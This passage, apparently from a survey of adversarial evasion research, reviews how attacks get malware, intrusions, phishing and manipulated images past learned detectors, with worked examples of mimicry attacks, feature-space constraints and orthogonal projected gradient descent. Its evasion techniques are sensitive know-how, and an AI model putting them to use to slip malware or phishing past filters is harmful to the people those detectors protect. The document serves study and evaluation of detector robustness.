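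Scano and colleagues say that no learned malware detector yet uses preprocessing to remove the kinds of code that attackers insert, because such code is hard to identify reliably. The two detectors they cite date from 2014 and 2017, which makes them weak evidence for a claim about current products. Pierazzi and colleagues are more cautious and consider an attack stronger if it would survive such preprocessing, since defenders tend to fix fragile features first.

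Whether plausibility matters depends on who looks at the object. Malware that runs in the background can succeed even if its code would puzzle an analyst. A phishing email has to deceive the person who reads it, so plausibility is part of the goal condition.

### A good change on paper can fail in practice

The feature mapping has no inverse, since some feature lists match no object and others match many. In practice, the attacker therefore has to edit the real object and check how its features change. Pierazzi and colleagues describe two ways to search for suitable edits. The attacker can try random edits and learn which ones help, or work out which change in the features would help most and look for an edit that comes close to producing it.

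Whichever way he searches, an edit may bring side-effect features with it. Suppose he wants to add one harmless-looking function call to an app. The call needs valid inputs, and the code that prepares them may depend on further code, all of which the detector may register. If x is the original feature list, δ the intended change and η the side-effect features, the new object has the features

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

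Scano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a detector that has three yes-or-no features. The following version uses invented labels and weights. The detector adds up the weights of the features that are present, subtracts 0.6, and rejects the app if the result is 0 or higher.

| Feature | In the original app? | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Contains the web address of a well-known advertising service | No (0) | −0.5 |
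| 2. Openly calls the function that sends text messages | Yes (1) | +1 |
| 3. Calls functions indirectly, looking them up by name while running | No (0) | +1 |

The original app has the features (0, 1, 0) and a score of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the detector rejects it. The best single change, judged by score alone, is to turn feature 2 off. The features become (0, 0, 0), the score falls to −0.6, and the detector would accept the app.

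But the malware makes its money by sending text messages, so the attacker cannot delete the call. He can only hide it by making it indirectly. This turns feature 2 off but has the side effect of turning feature 3 on, which gives (0, 0, 1) and leaves the score at 0.4. Adding the web address lowers the score only half as much as turning off feature 2 alone would, but it has no side effect. It gives (1, 1, 0) and a score of −0.1, so the detector accepts the app.

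The example also illustrates two results that Pierazzi and colleagues prove. First, an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on the numbers exists, provided that the limits on the numbers are no stricter than the limits on the object. The converse does not hold in general. In the example, the detector would accept the list (0, 0, 0), but neither of the attacker's two edits produces it. Second, the attacker can always turn a numerical attack into a real one if he can set every feature separately to any permitted value, as he can with the pixels of a digital image.

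An attacker who knew all the side effects in advance could allow for them. Scano and colleagues record the full effect of each edit in a column of a matrix E, with 1 for a feature that appears, −1 for one that disappears and 0 for no change. In the example, adding the web address has the column (1, 0, 0) and hiding the call has (0, −1, 1). Multiplying each column by the weights gives −0.5 for the address and 0 for the hidden call, which shows that adding the address is the better edit.

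Pierazzi and colleagues had argued that it was infeasible to compute these effects exactly in advance for software. Scano and colleagues filled in the matrix for Drebin, a 2014 Android malware detector, by simple text matching. Drebin's features are the presence or absence of named items such as permissions and web addresses, and the edits were small. Their success doesn't show that the same would be possible for larger edits or for a detector with less readable features.

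Pierazzi and colleagues' attack makes much larger edits. It copies working code from harmless apps into a malicious one, along with any other code it depends on. They estimated the side effects of each piece beforehand by inserting it into a minimal test app. When Scano and colleagues ran a repaired version of the attack against Drebin, these estimates accounted for an average of 5.0 changed features per app, but the finished apps had 20.7. Against a hardened version of Drebin, the figures were 13.3 and 26.6. The attack altered an average of about 914 components per app, such as classes, function calls and permissions, compared with about 9 for Scano and colleagues' own method. The extra features can affect the detector's score, and each added piece could also break the app, even though the inserted code is not supposed to run.

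### Three levels of test for an Android app

To preserve the malware's behaviour, Pierazzi and colleagues placed the copied code behind conditions that are always false, so the phone never executes it. They also installed and started the modified apps on a phone emulator. They called this a smoke test, a quick check that nothing is fundamentally broken, and acknowledged that it could not explore every path through an app. On that basis, they reported that all the successfully modified apps evaded the detector. These apps made up between 73.3% and 89.5% of attempts, depending on the setting. They excluded the other attempts because they attributed those failures to faults in a software tool.

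Scano and colleagues tested modified apps at three levels. At the lowest, an app passed if the tools could repackage it and it installed. At the second, they ran the app and searched the phone's log for fatal errors and for signs that inserted code had run when it should have stayed dormant. At the highest, they selected a set of Android functions, including some for storage and networking, recorded which ones the original app called, and checked that the modified app called them too.

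They used a real phone because some malware behaves differently when it detects an emulator. A program went through each app's screens in a fixed order, so the original and the modified version received the same treatment. Each pair ran for four minutes. This takes time, so they ran random samples of 50 apps, or all four when an attack had produced only four.

The DroidBreaker paper compares its attack with three others, including ADE (Li and Li, 2020) and AdvDroidZero (He and colleagues, 2023).

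| Attack | Repackages and installs | Runs without fatal errors | Makes the same monitored calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | 100/100 | 50/50 | 46/50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, as published | 4/4 | 0/4 | 0/4 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after one repair | 100/100 | 0/50 | 0/50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, after two repairs | 100/100 | 50/50 | 32/50 |
| ADE | 100/100 | 20/50 | 8/50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66/100 | 42/50 | 28/50 |

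The verdict on ADE depends on the test. Every app installed, so an evaluator who checked only installation would conclude that all of them survived. But of the 50 apps that the researchers ran, 30 crashed, and another 12 ran without crashing but did not make all the original's monitored calls. Even the installation result overstates ADE's success. ADE produced no usable app from Scano and colleagues' own collection, so they tested apps that ADE's creators had already released.

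The published version of Pierazzi and colleagues' attack produced only 4 apps from 100 attempts against Drebin and none against the hardened detector. All four apps installed, but none ran. Scano and colleagues first repaired the condition that guards the inserted code, then removed faulty classes that a supporting tool had added. After both repairs, every app in the sample ran. For the last test, they report 32 passes out of 50 in their table but 38 in their text, so the functional rate is either 64% or 76%.

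The apps may still have worked in the original experiment, since Scano and colleagues ran the attack years later, on Android 11, and report that its stability depends heavily on the versions of several development tools. The repaired version is a better test of preservation by construction. The inserted code was supposed to have no effect because it never runs, yet at least 12 of the 50 apps failed to make the same calls. The researchers attribute this to the added conditions, which still affect how the app runs.

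Scano and colleagues have an interest in the outcome, since they designed the test and one of the attacks it compares. Their attack, DroidBreaker, also discards edits that prevent repackaging before it begins, which almost guarantees a good result at the test's lowest level. However, they repaired one competing attack and say they are releasing the code for both their attack and their test, so others can check the comparison.

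The researchers are also more forgiving of their own attack's failures. They say that two of DroidBreaker's four failures are apps that break even when unpacked and repackaged without changes, and that the monitoring tool could not fully record the other two. Both explanations are plausible, but the same problems could account for some of the rivals' failures. The samples are also small, so AdvDroidZero's 28 passes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 69%. The researchers use these functional rates to scale down the attacks' success rates, so any error in the test carries over to those figures.

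An app can pass all three levels and still have lost its malicious function. A four-minute test may be too short for malware that waits for a certain date or an instruction from its operator. If the operator's server has shut down, the original does nothing harmful during the test, so there is no harmful behavior to compare with the modified version's. The researchers monitored only selected functions, and as they describe it, the check looks for whether each function is present. An app that contacts the wrong address might therefore pass because it still calls the networking function. Of the 50 sampled apps, 46 (92%) made the expected calls during a short session on one model of phone. This is good evidence that DroidBreaker rarely breaks an app outright, but weaker evidence that the malware would still steal what it was written to steal.

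One can check a phishing email at roughly the same levels: whether it displays properly, whether its link opens the copied page, and whether the recipient types in a password. Software can check the first two, but only people can show whether the message deceives anyone, so some researchers ask volunteers to judge phishing pages.

### When the original never behaves the same way twice

Comparing one run of the original with one run of the modified version works only if the original behaves the same way each time, and malware often doesn't. Its behaviour can depend on the network, on other running programs, and on delays or random choices that its author built in to frustrate analysts. If a call is missing from the modified version's run, the attack may have broken the program, or the program may just have taken a different path in that run.

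Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues (2024) faced this problem with Windows malware in *Tarallo*. They attacked detectors that run a program in a sandbox and classify it by its sequence of API calls (requests to the operating system). The attack adds calls to make the sequence look harmless. Variation between runs also affects the acceptance condition, because calls that make one sequence look harmless may not work for the next.

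Digregorio and colleagues measured how much harder it was to evade the detector with a real program than with a recording. When they only edited recorded sequences of calls, with full knowledge of the detector, up to 99% of the edited sequences passed. They then modified the malware itself, ran it again and scored the new sequence. The highest rate was again 99% (72 of 73 runs), but only in a restricted group of programs. Without that restriction, and with the loosest limit on added calls, 57% of runs passed with one version of the attack and 65% with the other. Variation between runs explains only part of this lower rate, because the attack also had fewer calls to choose from when modifying real programs than when editing recordings.

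To check that the malware still worked, the researchers ran each program five times before the changes and five times after. A program passed if every call that appeared with the same parameters in all five original runs also appeared with those parameters in at least one of the modified runs, and 89% of the modified programs did.

Digregorio and colleagues call 89% a lower bound, because some programs may have failed through ordinary variation rather than damage. They also suggest that this may explain why an earlier attack by Rosenberg and colleagues, which was evaluated without repeated runs, scored 100% for preserving behaviour.

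But the test can also pass a broken program. Suppose a piece of malware contacts a server in all five original runs but encrypts the victim's files in only four. The test ignores encryption because it is missing from one run, so a modified version that contacts the server but never encrypts anything would pass, even though it no longer does what the attacker wanted. More runs would make it easier for broken programs to pass, because fewer calls would appear in every original run and more would appear in at least one modified run. Comparing how often each action occurs before and after the changes would reveal the missing encryption. Without such a comparison, the true share of working programs could be above or below 89%.

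## How does a detector change which attacks are worth making?

An attacker can respond to a filter by sending a different message. In an invented example, a phisher can send 10,000 emails and has two messages to choose from. Message A is a convincing notice from the recipient's bank, which persuades 10% of the people who receive it. It closely resembles known phishing, so only 1% of copies pass the filter. Message B is a vague invitation to view a shared document. It persuades only 3% of the people who receive it, but 40% of copies pass.

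| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Victims without a filter | 1,000 | 300 |
| Emails that pass the filter | 100 | 4,000 |
| Victims with the filter | 10 | 120 |

The phisher would send A if there were no filter, but with the filter, B brings him twelve times as many victims as A does, so he switches. Each delivered copy of B is less than a third as likely to work as one of A.

In a test on copies of message A, the filter would stop 99% of the attacks. The harm falls by only 88% because the phisher stops sending A. His best option used to bring him 1,000 victims and now brings him 120.

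If s is the share of recipients a message persuades and p the share of copies that pass, 10,000 emails produce 10,000 × s × p victims. Without a detector, p is 1 for every message, so the attacker picks the message with the highest s. With one, he picks the message with the highest s × p. At B's pass rate of 40%, he would go back to A only if more than 12% of its copies got through. Blocking 99.9% of A instead of 99% would therefore protect nobody, while halving B's pass rate would cut the number of victims from 120 to 60.

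The calculation assumes that the phisher knows these rates and cannot send more email. If sending were free and nobody blacklisted him, he could get 1,000 victims again by sending about 83,000 copies of B.

### Attacks that imitate normal behaviour

Wagner and Soto (2002) studied a similar switch in intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers and networks for break-ins. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* examines a detector called pH, which monitors a program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. While the program runs normally, pH records every sequence of six consecutive calls. Later, it treats any sequence it has not recorded as a sign of attack.

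Let A be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts and M the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. An undetected attack exists if and only if

A ∩ M ≠ ∅,

which means that at least one sequence belongs to both sets. This is the condition for joint success, applied to all possible inputs at once. Wagner and Soto could describe both sets as finite-state machines, simple devices that read a sequence one step at a time, and a program can check two such machines for overlap quickly. Their searches took less than a second.

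Wagner and Soto started from a published attack on a file server. A disguised version had to keep the attack's effect, and every run of six system calls in it had to also occur in the server's normal use. The attacker could pad the sequence with calls that do nothing, and they found that nearly every system call can serve as padding.

The first search found no sequence of calls that both carried out the published attack and passed the detector. That attack ended by giving the intruder an interactive command line, and it relied on three calls that could not appear in any sequence the detector accepted. The researchers then changed the ending to a single prepared action, which added an account with full privileges to the machine. After a few hours of experimenting, they had an accepted sequence of more than 100 calls, eight of which carried out the attack. A stricter threshold would not have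 stopped it, because it contained no unfamiliar run of calls.

The intruder gave up the live session, as the phisher gave up message A, but may have lost little by doing so. Wagner and Soto assumed that an attacker would be just as happy with the new account. They tested only the acceptance condition, by checking the sequence against the record of normal behaviour. They inferred from their knowledge of the operating system that the modified attack would reach its goal, but they did not build it or run it on a protected machine. They tried only one attack on one program against one detector, which they say establishes a risk but does not measure its size.

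*Evading Network Anomaly Detection Systems* (Fogla and Lee, 2006) applied the same idea to network traffic. One detector in the paper, PAYL, records how often each byte value or short sequence of bytes occurs in normal traffic, and flags data whose frequencies differ too much. Attackers of the time often encrypted each copy of their code differently to defeat detectors that look for fixed patterns, but encrypted code tends to contain unusual bytes, which PAYL could detect. A "polymorphic blending attack" chooses the encryption so that the bytes occur about as often as in normal traffic, then adds filler to improve the match.

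The attack traffic had to keep the part that exploits a flaw in the target, the encrypted code, and the means of decrypting it, but it had to imitate only the byte statistics of normal traffic. Fogla and Lee note that network detectors typically rely on such simple measures because they have to process large volumes of traffic quickly. A blending attack is impossible if the parts the attacker cannot disguise already differ from normal traffic by more than the detector's threshold.

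Where a match is possible, Fogla and Lee prove that finding the best one is NP-complete, even with very simple encryption. This gives the defender only limited protection, because the attacker just needs a match within the threshold, and Fogla and Lee show how to translate the task into standard problems for which good solvers exist. Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, in *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, also found such attacks feasible against PAYL. Fogla and Lee's attacker knows the detector's features and algorithm and has a sample of normal traffic, so the attack is far from black-box.

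### Do realistic constraints protect a detector?

Network traffic has to follow the rules of its protocols, and a web address cannot be shorter than the host name inside it. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) starts from the expectation that attack algorithms will be less effective where inputs must obey such rules. In one sense this must be true, because an extra rule can only shrink the set of workable attacks. But the attacker needs only one, so he can still succeed even if the rules cut 10,000 workable versions of a malicious input to ten.

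Attacks designed for images usually ignore such rules. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, measured how often this produces impossible inputs. They used records of network connections, each with 11 features, and records of phishing and legitimate websites, each with 10. To learn the rules, their program listed every possible rule of a simple form and deleted any that a real example broke. This left 5,330 rules for the network data and 1,995 for the websites. One network rule was that a connection rejected immediately carries no data.

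The researchers then ran projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that changes many features slightly at each step. Up to 82% of the altered inputs broke a rule. They also designed an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, at most 10% of its inputs broke a rule, compared with nearly 60% for PGD, so much of the rule-breaking came from the choice of attack.

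Next, Sheatsley and colleagues repaired the invalid inputs with software that looks for values satisfying all the rules. It could change at most a fifth of the features, or about two. On the phishing data, enforcing the rules on PGD's inputs restored 34% of the detector's accuracy. However, the software failed to repair about 40% of these inputs, and the researchers counted every input that was still invalid as correctly classified. Some of the restored accuracy may therefore reflect the limit on repairs and not the detector's own classifications. The software could repair nearly 100% of the inputs from the one-feature attack.

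The network results are also limited because the researchers counted any wrong label as an error. Four of the five classes in the data were attacks, so the model could mistake one kind of attack for another, and that traffic would still not pass as harmless.

El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) tested repair more recently in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, a study of methods for explaining detectors' verdicts. Using four collections of network data, they attacked neural networks with PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which makes a single large change. A fixed routine then corrected records that broke the rules. For example, if a record did not use the TCP protocol, the routine set its TCP-only features to zero.

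| | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, size limit 0.1 | 63.7% | 51.5% |
| PGD, size limit 0.1 | 74.6% | 58.8% |
| FGSM, averaged over size limits up to 0.3 | 64.09 | 57.86 |
| PGD, averaged over size limits up to 0.1 | 52.86 | 44.99 |

Each average is the area under a curve of success against the size limit, divided by the range of limits. The two ranges differ, so the averages do not show which attack is stronger. When both attacks had a limit of 0.1, PGD did better.

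Repair made both attacks less successful, but at the 0.1 limit more than half the attempts still worked. The routine fixed rule violations without regard to the detector's score, so any evasion that survived was luck. An attacker who knew the rules would try to satisfy them and evade the detector at the same time.

In an invented example, a detector gives a malicious connection a score of 5 and rejects anything at 0 or above. The attacker may make three changes. Raising the average packet size by one step lowers the score by 2, and adding one step of delay between packets lowers it by 1.5. After two size increases, the average packet size equals the largest, so a third would make the record impossible.

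An attacker who ignores the rule raises the average three times and gets a score of −1. The detector would accept this record, but no real connection could produce it. Repairing the record to obey the rule lowers the average by one step, which raises the score to 1, and the detector rejects the connection. An attacker who searches only among valid records raises the average twice and adds one step of delay. The score is then 5 − 4 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the detector accepts the connection. An evaluator who tested only repair would have wrongly called the detector safe against this input.

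A search among valid inputs could find any repaired input that is valid and within the size limit, so the best result of such a search cannot be worse than the repaired input. However, repair can push an input past the size limit, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues did not control for this, so their figures are not a strict minimum. They state that they have not tested an attack that searches among valid inputs from the start.

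Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues had already made this comparison in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021). Their search starts with copies of the original input, which satisfies every rule. It repeatedly combines and alters them, keeping versions that do well on three measures: the detector's score, the distance from the original and how much they break the rules. The table gives the share of malicious inputs for which each attack succeeded. A random forest is a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

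| Detector | Ignoring the rules: evades, valid or not | Ignoring the rules: evades and is valid | Searching with the rules: evades and is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic, neural network | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Botnet traffic, random forest | 13.02% | 0% | 5.41% |
| Malware, random forest | 51.99% | 0% | 39.30% |
| Phishing addresses, random forest | 11.25% | 8.50% | 31.89% |

The researchers also tried repairing the inputs used to attack the neural network that detects botnet traffic (traffic from computers under an attacker's remote control). Repair made every input valid, but the detector then caught them all. For the same detector and the same rules, an evaluator could have reported a success rate of 0% if the attack met the rules after the search, or 100% if it met them during the search.

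Simonetto and colleagues tried a third approach on this network, adding a penalty for broken rules to PGD. Its success rate was also 0%, probably because the 360 rules pulled the search in conflicting directions. As in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment, the weakness of the attack made the detector seem more robust than it was.

An attack has to meet all the conditions at once. For every malware program, the search found a version of the features that evaded the detector and a version that was valid, but it found one that met both conditions for only 39.30% of programs. Against the random forest for botnet traffic, even the attack that ignored the rules evaded the detector only 13.02% of the time, so most of that detector's resistance seems to come from the model rather than the rules.

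Later researchers also built rules into the search. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) penalises broken rules while searching for a single change that works on many inputs. It reports gains in attack success of 2.90% to 47.90% relative to the strongest competing method. This wide range suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the setting.

Realistic rules defeat many attacks that ignore them, but they give much less protection against an attacker who takes them into account, and the remaining protection varies between detectors. The evidence supports this narrower claim rather than the one about constrained domains in general. These experiments altered feature lists, not real traffic or web pages, so even the success rates of attacks that search among valid inputs may overestimate joint success.

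### Going around the detector

An attacker may also reach his goal by a route that the detector does not monitor. Security researchers use the term "displacement" for cases where a defence moves an attack elsewhere instead of preventing it. Gilmer and colleagues' example of putting a bag over a stop sign is one such case. The four kinds of formula for evasion leave this option out because they all assume that the detector examines the attacker's input.

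Wagner and Soto describe an attack they call slipping under the radar. The detector they studied monitors only system calls, so it cannot detect harm that requires no system calls. In one of their examples, an intruder who controls a mail program changes "is" to "isn't" in every third email from a company's chief executive. The program still makes its usual calls, so the detector finds nothing unusual. Wagner and Soto thought an intruder could do only limited harm to the rest of the system this way.

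A detector can also monitor the right event but ignore the details that could reveal an attack. Almost all the detectors of this kind that Wagner and Soto knew of recorded only which system call a program made, so opening a harmless file looked the same as opening the password file.

For the phisher with messages A and B, the other route might be text messages, which the email filter does not check. Suppose he can send 10,000 texts instead of the emails, and they persuade 2% of recipients. He would get 200 victims, compared with 120 from message B, so he would give up email. If he could afford only 5,000 texts, he would get 100 victims, so he would do better to keep sending B.

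With the cheaper texts, the filter reduces the harm by 80%, from 1,000 victims to 200. In the email provider's records, the filter would appear to have stopped the phisher completely, because none of the 200 victims received an email from him.

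## Is it harder to fool a classifier and a detector together than a classifier alone?

An attacker who cannot go around the detector has to find an input that both reaches the goal and passes as harmless. Researchers have studied this search most closely on images, where the goal is a wrong label and software can check both conditions at once.

Suppose a classifier f sorts photographs into classes such as cats and trucks. A detector g looks for signs of manipulation, and the system discards any photograph that g rejects. The attacker starts from a photograph x and wants a version x′ that f assigns to a wrong class t. He needs

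- f(x′) = t, the goal condition;
- g(x′) < 0, the acceptance condition;
- d(x, x′) ≤ ε, the limit on how far x′ may be from x.

Any x′ that meets all three conditions also succeeds against f alone, so adding g cannot make the attack easier. How much harder it gets depends on how many of the images that fool f also pass g, and on how well the attacker can search for them.

### Why a second model complicates the search

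To fool f alone, the attacker can minimize a loss L(x′) that falls as f comes closer to giving the label t. Projected gradient descent lowers L step by step and, whenever a step exceeds the distance limit, moves back to the nearest allowed image. Moving back is easy when the limit applies to each pixel separately, because the attacker only has to cap each pixel's change at ε.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that an attack on a classifier alone works because the only constraint is a simple distance limit, while the complicated part, the neural network f, is what the attacker minimises. When there is also a detector, g, the attacker can minimise one network, but the other becomes a non-linear constraint. The images that g accepts can form a region of almost any shape, and there is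 no quick way to move back to the nearest accepted image.

The usual way round this is to add the two together and

minimise L(x′) + λ g(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where the weight λ sets how much the detector's score counts. The result depends heavily on λ, as an invented image with only two pixels shows. Let u and v be the changes to the pixels, with √(u² + v²) at most 1. Suppose that

L = 3.5 + 5u and g = −1.5 − 2u + 4v,

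and that f gives the wrong label once L is below 0. The unaltered image has L = 3.5 and g = −1.5, so f labels it correctly and g accepts it.

| Weight λ | Best change (u, v) | L | g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 0) | −1.5 | 0.5 | Wrong label, but rejected |
| 0.5 | (−0.89, −0.45) | −1.0 | −1.5 | Joint success |
| 2 | (−0.12, −0.99) | 2.9 | −5.2 | Accepted, but still labelled correctly |

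With a weight of 2, the attack uses almost all of its allowance to lower the score of an image that the detector already accepted. Bryniarski and colleagues call this "perturbation waste". Any weight from about 0.15 to 0.84 would have worked here, but the attacker doesn't know the range in advance. With real networks, a weight that suits the end of the search may be wrong at the start, and in the worst case no single weight works throughout.

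### Ten detectors that failed

An evaluator who picks a bad weight can mistake a weak attack for a strong detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven recent papers. Their attackers either didn't know about the detector, knew everything about it, or knew the method but not the trained model. In the last two cases, the attacks are adaptive, meaning the attacker designs them to beat the specific defence.

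To attack several detectors, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier f and the detector g into a single classifier with an extra class for manipulated images. They set the extra class's score to (g(x) + 1) times the highest ordinary class score. If that ordinary score is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when g(x) is above 0. An ordinary attack that makes the merged classifier output t therefore makes f output t and also evades g.

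One of the detectors, by Gong and colleagues, was a separate network trained to tell manipulated images from natural ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it recognised manipulated images with 98% accuracy when the attacker ignored it. The adaptive attack succeeded every time, and the average distance between the original and altered images rose only from 2.05 without the detector to 2.31 with it.

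A detector by Metzen and colleagues examined the inner layers of the classifier instead. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, still not aimed at the detector, it caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of natural images. The adaptive attack defeated it completely with changes that people could not see.

Another method, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on a statistical difference between natural and manipulated digits. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the pixels at the edge of the image, which are almost always black in MNIST but which the attacks had altered slightly. They found no such difference in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. An attacker who knows about the edge pixels can leave them unchanged.

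The most resistant method used dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. The detector runs an image through many random versions of the network and rejects it if their outputs vary too much. It still caught 60% of the manipulated images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, which used the merged classifier. They found that the measure of disagreement could vary by several orders of magnitude, so no weight balanced it against the rest of the loss. They then looked for images that several random versions of the network would all label t, and 98% of these attacks succeeded.

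The defence did make the attack harder. The attack needed changes about five times larger on CIFAR-10, though these were still invisible, and on MNIST the changes were close to visible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only defence of the ten that they had not completely broken.

### Steps that do not undo each other

Bryniarski and colleagues dropped the fixed weight. In their "selective" attack, each step works only on a condition the image does not yet meet. The attack lowers L until f gives the label t, and then lowers g.

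In the two-pixel example, the gradient of L is a = (5, 0) and that of g is b = (−2, 4). A gradient points in the direction of steepest increase, so the attack moves the opposite way. With a step size of 0.1, the first pixel falls by 1 after two steps against a, which gives L = −1.5 and g = 0.5. The label is now wrong, but the detector rejects the image. A third step, against b, gives L = −0.5 and g = −1.5, so both conditions hold, though the step reverses some of the earlier progress on L. When the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, steps against one can keep undoing the progress made by steps against the other.

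Their "orthogonal" attack removes the part of each step that would affect the other condition. While the label is still right, it replaces a with

a⊥ = a − ((a · b) / (b · b)) b,

where a · b means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. In the example, a · b = −10 and b · b = 20, so

a⊥ = (5, 0) + 0.5 × (−2, 4) = (4, 2).

Two steps of size 0.1 against (4, 2) lower L from 3.5 to −0.5 while g stays at −1.5. The attack reaches the same image as before in two steps instead of three. Once f gives the label t, a and b swap roles. The formula is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weight, here 0.5, the attack recalculates at every step. With real networks, the other score stays only approximately constant because the scores are not linear in the input. If the gradients pointed in exactly opposite directions, the step would be zero.

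Bryniarski and colleagues tried both attacks on four published detectors that nobody had broken. The attacks were adaptive, assumed an attacker with full knowledge of both models, and each aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives the joint success of the better attack when the detector's threshold rejects 5% or 50% of natural images. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

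| Detector | In the defenders' own tests, limit 0.01 | 5% false positives, limit 0.01 | 5% false positives, limit 0.031 | 50% false positives, limit 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 100% | 86.5% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector | at most 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

With the larger limit and 5% false positives, none of the detectors stopped any attacks. Even a threshold that rejected half of all natural images, which no real service could accept, stopped only a minority of attacks. The developers of Honeypot and Dense Layer Analysis confirmed that the altered images evaded their systems. The steganalysis result is less direct because the researchers rebuilt that detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network.

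Neither attack is always better. Against Dense Layer Analysis, with the smaller limit and a 5% false positive rate, the orthogonal attack succeeded 37% of the time and the selective attack 83%.

### What a robust detector would imply

Attacks can only reveal weaknesses in one detector at a time, but Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general limit on how much detection can help.

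He treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust for an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of x. One can turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects and that correctly labels every image within ε/2 of x.

Suppose this new classifier receives an altered image z, at most ε/2 from x. It works as follows:

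1. Run the original system on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search the images within ε/2 of z for one that the system does not reject, and return the label of that image.

The search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. Call the image it finds w. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, w) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, w) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

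Within that distance of x, the system either rejects an image or labels it correctly. It did not reject w, so it labeled w correctly.

An example on a line shows why the distance has to be halved. Let x be at 0 and ε be 8, so the search reaches 4 in each direction. If the attacker moves the image to 4 and the system rejects it, the search covers the points from 0 to 8, where every accepted point has the right label. If the attacker moves it to 5, the search covers 1 to 9 and might return a wrong label from beyond 8. Similarly, an error-correcting code can correct half as many errors as it can detect.

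Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an input that the classifier labels differently. If computing time is no concern, the option to reject therefore exactly doubles the distance at which a system can be robust.

The new classifier cannot be used in practice, because searching all the nearby images for one that a neural network accepts is intractable. But building it takes no additional training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. He concludes that a claim about a detector at distance ε should surprise people as much as the same claim about a classifier at ε/2.

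By this standard, the results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. For example, Miller and colleagues claimed that their detector kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best known one managed 30%. Tramèr thinks it more likely that the defenders tested against attacks that were too weak than that they unknowingly made a breakthrough. Most of the 14 evaluations did not use adaptive attacks.

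An adaptive attack can also be too weak. Raghuram and colleagues used one and reported that their detector withstood changes of size 8.9 on MNIST. That is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed changes that large could often just replace one digit with another. Tramèr's comparison figures date from about 2021, so applying his test today would require the results of current classifiers.

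The theorem doesn't rule out a practical detector where no practical classifier exists, because it doesn't cover efficient classifiers. Tramèr leaves open whether an efficient conversion is possible but thinks his method is unlikely to achieve it. Gluch and Goldwasser later took up the comparison in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (2025), cited in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024).

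The theorem also doesn't carry over to real objects such as emails. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and it assumes that every input within ε of x has the same right answer as x. Removing the link from the watch seller's email breaks that assumption.

### Detectors tested against joint attacks since 2024

Defenders have since begun to train and test detectors with joint attacks. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) left the classifier unchanged and retrained the detector on images that the orthogonal attack had optimised to fool both models. They used three sets of photographs: CIFAR-10, a collection of house numbers, and 50 classes from ImageNet. With a false-positive rate of 5% and changes to each pixel limited to 16/255, joint attacks succeeded on average 84% to 99% of the time before retraining, depending on the dataset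 and the attack, and 0% to 2% of the time afterwards.

The attacker in these tests had full access to both models, but the attacks were only partly adaptive. Lapid and colleagues retrained the detector with the orthogonal attack, then tested it with the same attack and a related selective attack. They did not design a new attack for the retrained detector.

Their results also suggest that the attacks were too weak to find evasions that existed, because success generally fell as the distance limit grew. A larger limit allows every change that a smaller one allows, so the best possible attack cannot do worse with it. Lapid and colleagues also found that the attack's loss now levelled off after a few steps, and took this as evidence of robustness. It could equally mean that the attack had no slope to follow, as happened with the neural networks in Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiment.

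Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, look for inconsistencies between the classifier's layers. They train small networks on natural images to reconstruct the values at earlier layers from those at a later one. Manipulated images tend to produce large errors at only a few layers. A second score compares the change in the classifier's output with the change in its inner values when the image is slightly transformed.

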